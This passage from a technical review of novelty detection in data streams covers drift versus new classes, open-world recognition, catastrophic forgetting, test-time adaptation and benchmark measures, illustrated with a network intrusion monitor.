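OLINDDA is wrong in four of the five cases. Its rule assumes that the known data surround a single centre, but here the centre lies in the empty gap between web requests and backups. OLINDDA treats an attack that falls into this gap as drift and may then retrain its model of normal traffic to include it. MINAS handles the gap but still fails when an attack starts close to known traffic or a known class jumps a long way.

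MINAS can also label the same group differently depending on how it reached its position. If backups lengthen by 5 units a day, each day's group lies within 10 of the previous one, so MINAS adds it to the model as "normal". After a month, "normal" extends to 220. Backups that jumped to 220 overnight would count as a new class. An attacker can exploit this by starting with connections that resemble backups and changing them slightly each day.

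Sudden drift is the harder case for distance rules, and Gaudreault found few methods that address it specifically.

Shang and colleagues use a different rule, based on how much of the data has changed. They point out that running a drift detector and a novelty detector side by side does not help, because both raise alarms for any change. Their method first groups incoming samples by the class that the classifier assigns. Within each group, it measures how far each sample's values in one hidden layer of the network are from a fixed reference point, chosen so that samples of a new class should lie farther away. It then compares these distances with those of the training data in two Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests.

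The first test leaves out the largest distances, for example the top 20%, and trims the training data in the same way. If the remaining distances still differ from those in training, the method reports drift. Otherwise, it repeats the test on all the samples and reports a new class if the full sets differ.

In the mixture formula, a new class adds aQ(x) without changing the shape of P(x), so removing the added part should restore the old distribution. The method assumes that drift moves most of a class at once. If only the backups within "normal" traffic move, it will probably report a new class, because the rest of that traffic still matches the old distribution.

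The user also has to guess the new class's share of the samples. If the method removes 20% of the samples but the new class makes up 40%, a quarter of the remaining samples are still new, and the method may report drift. If the share is 0.1%, the second test needs far more samples than the 100 to 250 that the researchers tried, so it will usually report nothing.

They tested their method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. They blurred images to simulate drift and added images from classes left out of training to simulate novelty. The method detected both kinds of change about as well as or better than four general methods for detecting distribution changes, and ran about 100 times faster. But they tested the two kinds of change separately, so the results do not show what happens when both occur together. Blurring also doesn't change an image's content, so it is virtual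 drift by their own definition.

### When drift looks more novel than a new class

Scores that flag single samples can fail in the opposite way, by ranking drifted samples of known classes as more novel than samples of new classes. Many image benchmarks cannot measure this failure because their new-class images also differ in style from the training images.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky built a dataset, ImageNet-OOD, to separate the effect of new classes from that of covariate drift. The known classes are those of ImageNet-1K, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and the new ones come from the larger collection it was drawn from. They removed new classes that overlapped with known ones, such as "frozen dessert" when "ice cream" was known, and spent 26 hours checking the rest by hand. This left 31,807 images in 637 classes.

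They then tested nine detection scores on 13 networks. The table gives the AUROC in percent for five of these scores. The new-class images are photographs in all three results columns. The known-class images are ordinary photographs in the first column, and art and other renditions (ImageNet-R) or sketches (ImageNet-Sketch) in the other two.

| Score | Against ordinary photographs | Against renditions | Against sketches |
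|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 79.8 | 48.0 | 46.4 |
| Maximum logit | 80.5 | 40.4 | 41.0 |
| Energy | 79.9 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 64.8 | 37.8 | 30.7 |
| Nearest neighbour | 59.3 | 36.9 | 26.3 |

All nine scores fell below 50% on renditions and sketches, which is worse than guessing. With the nearest-neighbour score, a sketch of a known object looks more novel than a photograph of an unknown one in about 74% of pairs. The old softmax score was the least affected, and no newer score beat it by a full point on ordinary photographs.

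Newer detectors such as energy reacted more strongly to renditions than to new classes, even when both were equally far from the training images. The researchers used a separate network to measure how far each image was from its nearest training image, because sketches may be less like the training photographs than the new classes are, which could have explained the stronger reaction.

Smaller changes can also make a known class look less familiar to a detector. When the researchers zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, a known class, the classifier still recognised it with 98% confidence. ViM, a newer detector, rated the original photograph as more familiar than 99% of the new-class images, but the zoomed version as more familiar than only 62% of them.

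The detectors were biased even in networks that had never been trained. Such a network has no known classes, so the AUROC should be about 50%. It was about 50% for the new classes, but the detectors scored blurry images as novel and noisy ones as familiar.

Some researchers want detectors to catch any input that the classifier gets wrong, whatever the cause. For that purpose, flagging a sketch is useful if the classifier mislabels it, and the softmax score was again the best of the nine. But when the goal is to find new classes, every drifted sample from a known class adds to the buffer, and if many of them drift in the same way, they form a group.

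These results come from image classifiers and may not carry over in detail to network traffic. Still, a monitor using similar scores could well rank the moved backups as more novel than an attack that resembles ordinary traffic.

### A few labels in the right place

A few labels can distinguish a new class from drift if analysts take them from the part of the stream that has changed. In the first example, 28% of connections were long, and 10 in every 28 of these were attacks. If analysts examine ten long connections picked at random, the chance of finding at least one attack is 1 − (18/28)¹⁰, or about 99%. If the cause is drift, all ten will be ordinary. For a tight group such as the forty attack connections, examining two or three may be enough.

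This works only if the analysts can recognise an attack they have never seen. If they mistake it for new backup software, the monitor will learn it as normal traffic.

When engineers retrain the classifier to include the new class, they also add samples of that class to the reference data. The mixture P′(x) replaces P(x) as the reference distribution, so detectors that monitor inputs stop reacting to the class. Error monitors can then count mistakes on it as they do for any other class, and later changes in its inputs are ordinary drift in a known class.

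## How is a new class added to the classifier, and what can go wrong?

A classifier that has learned one new class will eventually encounter another, so detection, labelling and retraining have to form a cycle. Bendale and Boult (2014) named this cycle open-world recognition in *Towards Open World Recognition*. Let Kₜ be the set of known classes at time t. The system gives each sample either a class from Kₜ or the label 0 for "unknown". People label the unknown samples, and any new classes they find are added to Kₜ to form Kₜ₊₁. The system learns to recognise these classes without starting from scratch, then resumes flagging unknown samples.

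Bendale and Boult also require every class to have limited "open space risk", the share of the region assigned to the class that lies far from all known training samples. The network monitor does badly on this measure because it assigns every possible connection to one of its three classes, even connections far from any training sample.

Their algorithm, Nearest Non-Outlier, makes the update very cheap. It describes each class i by the average μᵢ of its samples, applies a learned transformation W to the features, and accepts a sample x for class i only if

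1 − ‖Wᵀx − Wᵀμᵢ‖/τ > 0

A class can accept x only if x lies within a distance τ of the class average. If no class accepts x, it is unknown. To include the new attack, the monitor's engineers would average the labelled attack connections and add the result to the list of class averages. With τ = 5, a connection 2 units from the new average scores 0.6 and can count as the attack, while one 8 units away scores −0.6 and cannot.

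Learning the transformation is the slow step. It took 15 hours for 50 categories of photographs and 22 hours for 200, and Bendale and Boult then kept it fixed while they added classes. New classes must therefore be separated using features chosen for the old ones. If the monitor's transformation leaves out byte counts, the attack's average may lie among ordinary traffic however many attack connections the analysts label.

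### Open-world object detection

*Towards Open World Object Detection* (Joseph, Khan and colleagues, 2021) applied the cycle to object detectors, which are programs that find and name objects in images. The detector marks unfamiliar objects as unknown, and a person picks out the classes of interest and supplies training examples. Many unknown objects never become classes because nobody needs them to. In the standard test, researchers divide 80 everyday classes, such as "dog" and "fork", into four groups of 20. They introduce one group at a time and treat classes from later groups as unknown.

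*NEST* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same four stages and fine-tunes the detector on a small balanced set of images after each new group. The paper also shows that the detector needs an "unknown" output. Without one, the detector labelled trucks as cars in 66% of cases, so a person reviewing the unknown objects would never have seen those trucks.

### Three ways to extend a classifier

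The least disruptive way to add a class is to train a separate binary classifier for each class, as Gaudreault does in CASCADE. To add the attack, engineers would train one more classifier, with attack connections as positive examples and stored samples of other classes as negative ones. The existing classifiers don't change, so they forget nothing, but none of them has learned to reject the attack. For example, the "normal" classifier might give an attack connection a probability of 0.93, above its threshold of 0.90, while the attack classifier gives it 0.95. Both accept the connection, and choosing the higher probability is safe only if the two classifiers' probabilities are comparable.

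An ensemble such as ECSMiner's learns a new class gradually, starting with the first labelled chunk that contains enough samples of that class. It can also lose classes. If every new classifier replaces an old one, the whole ensemble is replaced in 12,000 samples, or about three hours of the monitor's traffic.

A neural network needs an extra output for the new class. Joseph and colleagues reserve spare outputs in advance and hold their logits at a large negative value, so that softmax gives them almost no probability until they are assigned to new classes. Training on the new class usually changes the features that all classes share, which can reduce accuracy on the old classes.

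### Forgetting old classes

Suppose engineers continue training the monitor's network on only the forty attack connections. Every training step raises the attack's logit and lowers the others, and no example trains the network to recognise a port scan. Soon it labels port scans as the new attack. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

Joseph and colleagues measured how much an object detector forgets old classes when it learns new ones. They used mean average precision, a score out of 100 that reflects how many objects a detector finds and how many of its boxes are right. A standard detector scored 56.2 on the first 20 classes. After training on 20 more classes without the old examples, it scored 4.1 on the first 20. Fine-tuning on a small balanced set of stored examples raised that score to 51.1.

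The table shows how many examples their own detector, ORE, needed. All figures come from the stage after the second group of classes.

| Stored examples per class | Score on old classes | Unknown objects labelled as a known class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.7 | 9,268 |
| 10 | 46.8 | 8,211 |
| 50 | 52.4 | 7,772 |
| 100 | 52.3 | 11,065 |
| 400 | 53.2 | 11,461 |

Ten examples per class prevent most of the performance loss on old classes. With more than 50, performance on those classes barely improves, and the detector mistakes more unknown objects for known ones.

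Forgetting explains only a small part of the decline at later stages. By the fourth stage, ORE's score on previously learned classes had fallen to 30.0, but a reference detector with access to all the labels scored only 32.5. Most of the decline therefore comes from including harder-to-detect classes in the average.

Classes that look alike interfere with one another more. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperbolic Geometry for Open-World Object Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery*, added four classes to a detector that already recognised 16 in aerial images. The basic detector's score on the old classes fell from 69.2 to 59.5. The score of their version, which moves similar-looking objects of different classes apart in feature space, fell only from 71.3 to 68.6.

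Engineers will notice forgetting only if they test each old class after every update, because overall accuracy barely reflects rare classes.

### Who supplies the labels

At five minutes per connection, giving ECSMiner the true labels of all the monitor's traffic would take over 8,000 hours a day.

Active learning reduces labelling time by having people label only selected samples. In MINAS-AL, a variant of MINAS, an expert labels a few samples to identify the groups the algorithm has found. If clustering forms one group for every 40 of the monitor's 5,085 daily flags, there are about 127 groups. Checking three connections from each would take about 32 hours, compared with 424 hours to check every flag. Testing the groups for cohesion first would leave fewer to check.

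However, a group can be mixed. If it contains 30 attack connections and 10 ordinary ones, three connections picked at random will all be attacks 41% of the time. The analysts would then label the whole group as an attack, and the 10 ordinary connections would enter the training set with the wrong label.

Other methods use no labels once the stream begins. They can separate groups, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the groups have no names until someone matches them to real classes. With such a method, the monitor could report a fourth class, but not whether it was an attack or a software update.

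### Learning new classes from predictions

In *Resilient Class-Incremental Learning*, Li, Malialis and Polycarpou (2026) tested learning without labels on drifting streams where most classes are rare. Their method, SCIL (Streaming Class-Incremental Learning), starts from labelled data, usually 1,000 samples of a common class and 30 of each known rare class.

In SCIL, an autoencoder compresses each sample, and a small neural network classifies the compressed version. If the sample's reconstruction error is larger than that of every stored sample of the predicted class, SCIL puts it in a queue for a possible new class. When the queue holds 30 samples, SCIL declares a new class and trains a new model on stored samples from all classes, which limits forgetting. It also creates artificial samples of rare classes by interpolating between real ones. Every 2,000 samples, SCIL updates the model, using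 its earlier predictions as true labels.

Li and colleagues tested the methods on nine streams of 5,000 to about 56,000 samples, each of which started with one or two classes and ended with three to ten. They scored each method by its G-mean, the geometric mean of the shares of each class that it labels correctly, so a method that misses one class completely scores zero. SCIL had the best average G-mean on six of the nine streams. Its scores ranged from 0.82 to 0.999, and those of MINAS ranged from 0.25 to 0.89.

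Updating the classifier mattered far more on handwritten digits than on network intrusions. On the digits, where eight of the ten classes were new, SCIL scored 0.92 and a version without incremental learning scored 0.21. On the intrusions, the scores were 0.954 and 0.949. Most of the drift was artificial, even in real data. For the intrusion stream, the researchers created it by multiplying the values by 0.9.

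### Noise that becomes a class

SCIL does not require the 30 queued samples to resemble one another. Suppose the monitor used SCIL with 1,000 stored ordinary connections. By the ranking argument behind conformal p-values, at least about one in 1,000 new ordinary connections, or about 100 a day, would have a larger error than any stored one. If SCIL flagged these and 90 attack connections a day, the queue would fill in under four hours and hold about 16 ordinary connections and 14 attacks.

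Before training, SCIL discards the samples farthest from the queue's geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the samples. It uses this point because a few outliers barely move it. This works if the 16 ordinary connections lie in different directions from the attacks, since their effects on the median then partly cancel. If they all lie on the same side, the median falls among them and SCIL may discard attacks instead.

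Li and colleagues showed the value of this cleaning step on handwritten digits. Without it, SCIL added misclassified 0s to the class for 2s, and that class then surrounded the real 0s. When a new class is made of noise, analysts see a label they cannot explain, and the classifier may assign it to more and more known samples.

### Classes that return

A class can also disappear and come back. If nobody tries to guess passwords for three hours, ECSMiner's ensemble may no longer contain a classifier trained on that class. The next attempt then looks new, so analysts investigate a familiar attack again and may give it a second name. MINAS's sleep memory reduces this risk. Li and colleagues accept that SCIL may forget rare classes after long inactivity, because this limits the resources needed for training.

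SCIL's queues can cause a less obvious kind of forgetting. Each rare class keeps the 30 most recent samples predicted to belong to it. While the class is absent, only misclassified samples can enter its queue, and 30 of them replace every genuine sample. If the monitor wrongly labelled 0.1% of its traffic as password guessing, that class's queue would lose all its genuine samples in about seven hours. The label would still exist, but the next update would train the network to use it for ordinary traffic.

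Engineers can prevent both problems by keeping a fixed archive of confirmed samples for every class and comparing each new group with it. The comparison can still fail if the class has drifted while it was absent from the stream.

### Updates that hide a new class

Engineers often update a classifier without labels simply to keep up with drift. In test-time adaptation, the classifier adjusts itself to incoming samples while it is labelling them. A widely used method, Tent, minimises the entropy of the predictions:

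H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Tent lowers the entropy of the network's predictions, which concentrates the probability on one class and makes the network more confident. This helps with blurred or noisy images of known classes. But Tent does the same with samples from new classes, which pushes them towards whichever known class they already resemble most.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, explain part of the mechanism. The last layer's weights stay fixed during adaptation, so the network gains confidence mainly by lengthening its feature vectors, for both known and unknown samples. Connection B, from the earlier scoring example, had logits of 2, 1 and 0 and a softmax novelty score of 0.335. Tripling the length of its feature vector would change the logits to roughly 6, 3 and 0. The score would fall to 0.05, below the threshold of 0.1,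 and the monitor would stop flagging B.

Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, measured the effect on detection. Their known images showed animals and vehicles, and their unknown images showed house numbers. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, to both sets and mixed the two sets equally in batches of 200. The table gives accuracy on known classes and AUROC, both in percent.

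| Update method | Accuracy on known classes | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 81.7 | 77.9 |
| Tent | 85.3 | 70.0 |
| SoTTA, which learns only from confident predictions | 86.3 | 68.1 |
| OSTTA, which reduces the weight of doubtful samples | 85.1 | 74.5 |
| UniEnt, which raises the entropy of suspected unknowns | 84.6 | 87.2 |

Tent made the classifier more accurate on known classes but worse at detecting new ones, so engineers who checked only accuracy would consider the update a success. SoTTA had the highest accuracy and the lowest AUROC, probably because unknown images that the network confidently mislabels pass its filter. *Towards Robust Multimodal Open-set Test-time Adaptation via Adaptive Entropy-aware Optimization* (2025) likewise attributes Tent's poor detection to lowering the entropy of all samples, which does not widen the gap between known and unknown ones.

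UniEnt did much better by first separating out the samples that are probably unknown. But Zhao and colleagues tested entropy and energy scores for this sorting on four image benchmarks, and even the best possible threshold sorted only about 60% to 76% of samples correctly. When a sample is missorted, the update makes the network more confident if the sample is unknown and less confident if it is known, which is the opposite of what is intended.

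*Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (Hu, Bian and colleagues, 2026) improves the sorting by combining an uncertainty score from the updated network with a similarity score from a copy of the original network that stays frozen, like OWADD's second autoencoder. On a combined measure of how well a method classifies known samples and rejects unknown ones, its method beat the strongest alternatives by 2.08 percentage points on one group of benchmarks and 1.28 on another.

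Li and Shelhamer also replaced softmax with a separate probability for each class, so that the probabilities could all be low at once. Tent then raised accuracy from 81.5% to 85.1% and AUROC from 80.6% to 83.0%.

New classes made up half the samples in Li and Shelhamer's main test, but only 0.1% of the monitor's traffic. A class that rare would have little direct influence on the updates. But adapting to ordinary connections also lengthens feature vectors, so the attack's novelty score could still fall.

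The only visible sign may be a drop in flags, which is easily mistaken for an improvement. Engineers can check by running a frozen copy of the old detector beside the updated one and having an analyst examine the samples that only the old copy flags. Some of these will be ordinary samples that the new version has rightly adapted to.

### Deliberate interference

Anyone who can send samples into a stream can influence a system that learns from it. An attacker may be able to make harmful traffic look familiar, replace the stored examples of a class, or send so many odd but harmless samples that analysts run out of time. Engineers can reduce the damage by requiring a person to approve each new class, limiting how much any one source contributes to training, and keeping earlier versions of the model to restore. Approval works less well against gradual changes, because each step may look harmless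 to the reviewer.

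## How well do novelty detectors work on streams?

An engineer choosing a novelty detector needs to know how many samples from new classes it misses, how many false alarms it raises, whether the groups it forms match real classes, and how soon it finds a new class. No single measure covers all four. Researchers also use different measures and build their test streams differently, so the same algorithm can look strong in one paper and nearly useless in another.

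### The measures

Gaudreault and Branco (2025), in *Prioritizing the Essential*, propose a common set of measures, and Gaudreault's thesis uses them to compare algorithms. The main ones are:

- Mnew is the miss rate and Fnew is the false alarm rate, with samples labelled "unknown" counted as flagged.
- M1 is the harmonic mean of 1 − Mnew and 1 − Fnew. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that misses every new sample or flags every known one.
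- Adjusted mutual information (AMI) measures how well a method's groups match the true classes.
- Time to detection is the number of samples of a new class that arrive before the method first reports a group for that class. The network monitor's new attack supplies 100 connections a day, so a time to detection of 131 would mean about 31 hours.

AMI starts from mutual information (MI), which is how much a sample's group reveals about its true class. It then subtracts E, the amount that random groups of the same sizes would reveal on average:

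AMI = (MI − E) / (H − E)

where H is the average entropy of the two groupings. Random groups score about 0 and a perfect match scores 1. Unlike purity, AMI gives no credit for putting every sample in its own group. That method would score 0, because random groups of one sample reveal just as much.

The table shows M1 for four imaginary detectors on one day of the monitor's traffic, which contains 99,900 connections from known classes and 100 from the new attack.

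| Detector | Miss rate | False alarm rate | M1 | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything as known | 100% | 0% | 0 | No flags |
| Tosses a coin for each connection | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.1% |
| Cautious | 70% | 5% | 0.46 | 0.6% |
| Strong | 10% | 5% | 0.92 | 1.8% |

The cautious detector has a lower M1 than the coin toss, although its flags are six times as likely to be correct. The strong detector's M1 looks excellent, but 98% of its flags are wrong because the attack is rare.

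M1 also counts a new-class sample as caught while it is still waiting in the buffer, even if no group ever forms around it.

### A comparison on 11 datasets

Gaudreault compared CASCADE with four other methods on nine real and two synthetic datasets of 10,000 to 2.4 million samples each. The four included ECHO, a relative of ECSMiner that uses true labels only for samples it classifies with low confidence. The most common 55% of classes in each dataset were known, and 30% of their samples formed the training set. The rest of the data arrived as a stream.

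| Method | True labels during the stream | Average M1 | Average AMI | New classes found, out of 26 | Average time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECHO | Some | 0.53 | 0.40 | 17 | 415 |
| CASCADE | None | 0.45 | 0.36 | 13 | 131 |
| MINAS | None | 0.32 | 0.31 | 16 | 260 |
| ECSMiner | All, after a delay | 0.31 | 0.31 | 13 | 463 |
| ECSMiner without labels | None | 0.09 | 0.29 | – | – |

The last row has two gaps because that version of ECSMiner cannot tell one new class from another.

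Labels do not always improve novelty detection. ECSMiner eventually received the true label of every sample but had a lower average M1 than CASCADE, which received none. ECHO scored 0.94 on one synthetic dataset but 0 on two real ones.

CASCADE had the highest M1 of the three label-free methods on eight of the 11 datasets. However, a statistical test on the rankings found no significant difference between CASCADE and MINAS in M1, or among the five methods in AMI. Eleven datasets are too few to show which method is best because the scores vary so much between them. CASCADE's M1 ranged from 0 to 0.74. ECSMiner without labels scored 0.74 on the dataset where CASCADE scored 0, and at most 0.18 on the other ten.

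The Nursery dataset contains 12,960 ranked applications to nursery schools. Its two new classes are its rarest, and one has only two samples, too few for any method to find a group. CASCADE detected neither class but still had the highest AMI, 0.59, because AMI also reflects how well a method labels known classes. Similarly, on NSL-KDD, a dataset of network connections, ECSMiner without labels had an M1 of 0 but the best AMI of all five methods, 0.63.

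The average times to detection are misleading too, because each covers only the classes that the method found. On the 12 classes that both methods found, MINAS needed 58 samples on average and CASCADE needed 138. CASCADE's overall average is still half of MINAS's, because MINAS's includes two classes in an insect dataset that it found after about 1,700 samples each and CASCADE never found.

A method can also detect a new class quickly and then fail to recognise the rest of it. On NF-UNSW-NB15-v2, a dataset of 2.4 million network records, MINAS found four new types of attack after 4 to 20 samples each, but its M1 was only 0.09.

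A detector can also set aside many samples from new classes without grouping them into classes. On NDSec1, another dataset of network traffic, CASCADE had an M1 of 0.56, so it must have sent many new-class samples to its buffer. But no method grouped any of the four new attacks in that dataset, so analysts relying on CASCADE would have had a buffer of suspicious records and no report of a new attack.

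### New network attacks

CASCADE's M1 on NF-UNSW-NB15-v2 was 0.12. At a 5% false alarm rate, that score would mean catching about 6% of the new attacks, hardly better than flagging 5% of the traffic at random. ECSMiner scored 0 on the same dataset even with labels, while ECHO scored 0.78. A few labels for the doubtful samples made a large difference on this dataset.

Gaudreault also tested an early version of CASCADE's classifiers, without the buffer or clustering, on five intrusion datasets. Each test left one type of attack out of training and measured how many of that attack's samples the classifiers rejected as unknown. The table shows seven of the 13 results.

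| Attack left out of training | Dataset | Share of its samples caught | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shellcode | NF-UNSW-NB15-v2 | 97.9% | 15.7% |
| Brute force | NDSec1 | 73.7% | 99.0% |
| Password guessing over SSH | CIC IDS 2017 | 70.2% | 47.2% |
| Denial of service | NSL-KDD | 9.4% | 98.7% |
| Infiltration | CIC IDS 2017 | 1.3% | 88.3% |
| Web attack | CIC IDS 2017 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
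| Password guessing over FTP | NF-CSE-CIC-IDS2018-v2 | 0% | 0% |

The classifiers caught more than half of the unfamiliar samples in five of the 13 tests, and less than a tenth in another five. A detector's success on one unfamiliar attack is weak evidence that it will catch another, even one of the same type. The classifiers caught most of the password guessing over SSH in one dataset but none of it over FTP in another.

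A new attack that the novelty detector misses may still raise an alarm if the classifier mistakes it for a known attack. But when Gaudreault left denial-of-service attacks out of the NSL-KDD training data, the system raised an alarm for only 59% of all attack connections, compared with 99.98% when training included every class. Many of the unfamiliar attacks must have passed as normal traffic.

The thresholds on each classifier's probability helped on average. Across 29 tests, including some on data from other fields, they raised the share of new samples caught from 23% to 43% and the share of flags that were correct from 58% to 65%. But on NF-CSE-CIC-IDS2018-v2, which has 18.9 million records, they raised the share of normal traffic labelled as an attack from 0.05% to 53%, even when no class was left out of training.

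These tests split each dataset into training and test data instead of replaying it as a stream, so the classifiers did not have to handle traffic that changed over time.

### When classes overlap

Komorniczak tested how well OWADD recognises new-class samples on 150 synthetic streams with five, seven or nine new classes. The streams had no drift, and a generator setting controlled how far apart the classes were. The main measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of known samples accepted and the share of new samples flagged, so guessing scores 0.5.

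The paper counts known samples as the positive class, so its "recall" is the share of known samples accepted and its "specificity" is the share of new samples flagged. In Gaudreault's attack tests, recall means the share of new samples caught. Reading the paper's recall in Gaudreault's sense would make MINAS's 0.97 look like near-perfect detection of new classes, but MINAS accepted 94% of the new samples as known.

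The table avoids both words. It shows results for streams with five new classes at the smallest and largest separation.

| Method | Overlapping: known accepted | Overlapping: new flagged | Overlapping: balanced accuracy | Well apart: known accepted | Well apart: new flagged | Well apart: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWADD | 81% | 42% | 0.61 | 84% | 92% | 0.88 |
| ECSMiner | 73% | 47% | 0.60 | 69% | 99.6% | 0.84 |
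| MINAS | 97% | 6% | 0.51 | 97% | 80% | 0.89 |
| One-class support vector machine | 45% | 73% | 0.59 | 48% | 99% | 0.74 |

When classes overlapped, OWADD had the best balanced accuracy but still missed 58% of the new samples. In such data, new samples often fall inside one of MINAS's known micro-clusters. When classes were well separated, MINAS matched OWADD, and with nine new classes it did slightly better, scoring 0.93 to OWADD's 0.90.

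The settings explain some of these results. The one-class support vector machine accepted fewer than half of the known samples in both conditions because Komorniczak set ν to 0.5, which lets up to half of the training samples fall outside the boundary. None of the methods received labels after the first chunk of the stream, so ECSMiner ran without the updates it was designed to rely on.

### Images and sound

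In *DualMem*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined what three open-world object detectors marked as "unknown" in images. For PROB, a strong detector, only 9.1% of the "unknown" outputs matched real objects from classes it had not yet learned. Another 46.3% were background, 23.9% were objects from known classes, and the remaining 20.8% overlapped an object too loosely to count either way. The share that matched real objects from unlearned classes was 2.1% for OW-DETR and 9.6% for HypOW.

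The 9.1% may be too low, because people labelled only 80 classes in these images. If PROB detected a lamp, which is not one of the 80, the detection would count as background. The figure also depends on how many classes are still unknown. PROB's figure fell to 2.0% at the third stage of the test, when only 20 of the 80 classes remained unknown.

PROB's internal features contain information that its final score doesn't use. Its score for whether a region contains an object separated real unknown objects from background with an AUROC of only 0.64, while a simple classifier trained on the internal features reached 0.91. Xiao and colleagues built a filter that compares each "unknown" region with stored examples of real objects and of background, and it removed 59% of PROB's background errors. If it removed nothing else, the share of "unknown" regions that are real unknown objects would rise from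 9.1% to about 12%. The filter also needs labelled examples from the classes that the detector is supposed to discover, which aren't available in a real stream.

Results for sound are no better. *Towards Open World Sound Event Detection* (Pham, Le and Le, 2026) adapted this kind of detector to find events such as sirens and dog barks in recordings and mark their start and end. On URBAN-SED, a dataset of city sounds, the system found 28.6% of unseen events with three known classes and 33.4% with six. On DESED, a dataset of household sounds, it found 18.3% and 14.0%. These were the best results among the systems tested in the paper.

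Pham and colleagues measured only the share of unseen events that their system found, because nobody has labelled every sound in the recordings that might count as unknown. A system can raise that share by guessing more often. When they let their system propose up to 30 events per recording instead of 12, the share on URBAN-SED rose from 20.9% to 36.2%, while the system's score on known classes fell only from 47.9 to 46.3. The results do not show how many of the extra guesses were wrong.

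### Why the numbers are hard to compare

The way researchers build a stream can change a detector's score as much as the choice of algorithm. Gaudreault ran over 1,300 experiments on 24 datasets, changing one feature of the stream at a time. The table shows the average change in M1 on datasets with one known and one new class.

| Change to the stream | MINAS | ECHO | ECSMiner | ECSMiner without labels |
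|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new class appears after a delay, not at the start | +0.12 | +0.10 | +0.01 | +0.14 |
| Training uses 80% of the known-class samples, not 20% | +0.07 | +0.04 | −0.23 | −0.10 |
| Samples of one class arrive in long runs | +0.03 | +0.07 | −0.03 | +0.07 |

CASCADE's lead over MINAS in the 11-dataset comparison was 0.13, so a different set-up could plausibly have reversed it. The effects of the set-up also vary with the data. On datasets with several new classes, long runs lowered MINAS's M1 by 0.08 and ECSMiner's by 0.17.

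On one dataset, ECSMiner's time to detection rose from 2,989 samples to 13,898 when the share of known-class samples used for training rose from 20% to 80%. A larger training set probably hurts ECSMiner because it leaves a shorter stream, and ECSMiner learns new classes from labels that arrive during the stream.

Researchers make most of these streams from static datasets, choosing which classes to call new and the order in which to replay the rows. In the 11-dataset comparison, every class had the same chance of supplying the next sample, however rare it was in the original data. With ten classes, each new attack therefore makes up about a tenth of the stream until its samples run out, which is 100 times the share of the monitor's new attack. This makes it far easier for a buffer to fill with similar samples. Gaudreault calls the lack of public intrusion datasets that are true streams a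 major limitation.

Some of the data are also old. The connections in NSL-KDD come from a network that researchers simulated in 1998, so success on them is weak evidence that a detector would recognise attacks on a modern network. Newer collections reduce this problem. Synthetic streams like Komorniczak's have a different weakness, because the generator's settings determine how hard the task is.

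Results for the same algorithm can differ widely between papers. ECSMiner without labels averaged an M1 of 0.09 in Gaudreault's comparison. Komorniczak also ran ECSMiner without labels after the start, and its M1, calculated from the shares in the table above, would be 0.57 with overlapping classes and 0.81 with well-separated ones. The two versions may differ in detail, but the data and settings probably account for most of the gap.

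Komorniczak tuned on the kind of stream used in the test, which an engineer facing an unknown attack cannot do. Gaudreault tuned by hiding known classes, which is more realistic, but had enough computing power to try only one choice of hidden classes for the largest datasets. Both researchers were also testing their own methods against other people's. Code for many older methods is not public, so Gaudreault reimplemented several, and small differences from the original code could affect those methods' scores.

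An average over many datasets may also be the wrong summary. *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (2025) argues that an evaluation should reflect the objectives of a particular use. For example, in *How to detect novelty in textual data streams?* (2019), Christophe, Velcin and colleagues tested five methods on a New York Times archive. They removed all articles on a topic from the first year, kept those in the next three, and measured how well each method ranked the returning articles as new.

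For football, a method that tracks how quickly word counts rise scored an AUROC of 0.64, while the other four scored below 0.30, much worse than guessing. For theatre, the best method compared each article with its nearest neighbours and scored 0.74, while the word-count method scored 0.51. Football articles arrive in seasonal bursts and resemble one another, so later ones probably looked familiar once a few had appeared. Similarly, the forty attack connections made one another look normal to the local outlier factor.

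Engineers can get a more relevant figure by testing a detector on their own data. They can hide a known class, replay the traffic in its original order, and remove examples of that class until it is as rare as the attacks they worry about. This avoids testing only on new classes that are common.

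## What are the limits of the open-world assumption?

The open-world assumption means only that K ⊊ Y, so the stream contains at least one class missing from the training set. This is almost certainly true for the network monitor, so some connections will get a wrong label. The assumption does not specify how many there will be, when they will arrive or what they will look like, so nobody can build a detector from it alone. Engineers who test a detector by hiding a known class also assume that real new classes will resemble the hidden one, which the open-world assumption does not guarantee.

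Every method described so far therefore relies on more than the open-world assumption. Novelty scores depend on new classes lying away from the known ones, and buffers depend on the samples of a new class arriving in cohesive groups. Updating the classifier depends on somebody being able to name the group. Any of these conditions can fail even when the open-world assumption is true.

### No score suits every new class

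Suppose the monitor records one number x for each connection, and known traffic follows N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A new attack follows N(2, 1). The simplest novelty score is x itself. Its AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack connection n scores higher than a randomly chosen known connection k. The difference n − k has mean 2 and variance 2, so this chance is Φ(2/√2) = 0.92, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of N(0, 1).

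Another natural score is the distance from 0, the centre of the known data. The attack connection scores higher if n² > k², which happens when n − k and n + k have the same sign. These two numbers are independent and each is positive with probability 0.921, so the AUROC is 0.921² + 0.079² = 0.855.

Scoring by x looks better until an attack falls on the other side of ordinary traffic. The table adds an attack drawn from N(−2, 1) and another from N(0, 0.01). The connections in the second attack are nearly identical and lie in the middle of ordinary traffic.

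| New class | Score x | Score −x | Distance from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(2, 1) | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.855 |
| N(−2, 1) | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.855 |
| N(0, 0.01) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.06 |

Distance is the safer choice if nobody knows which side the attack will fall on, but it performs far worse than random guessing on the attack in the middle.

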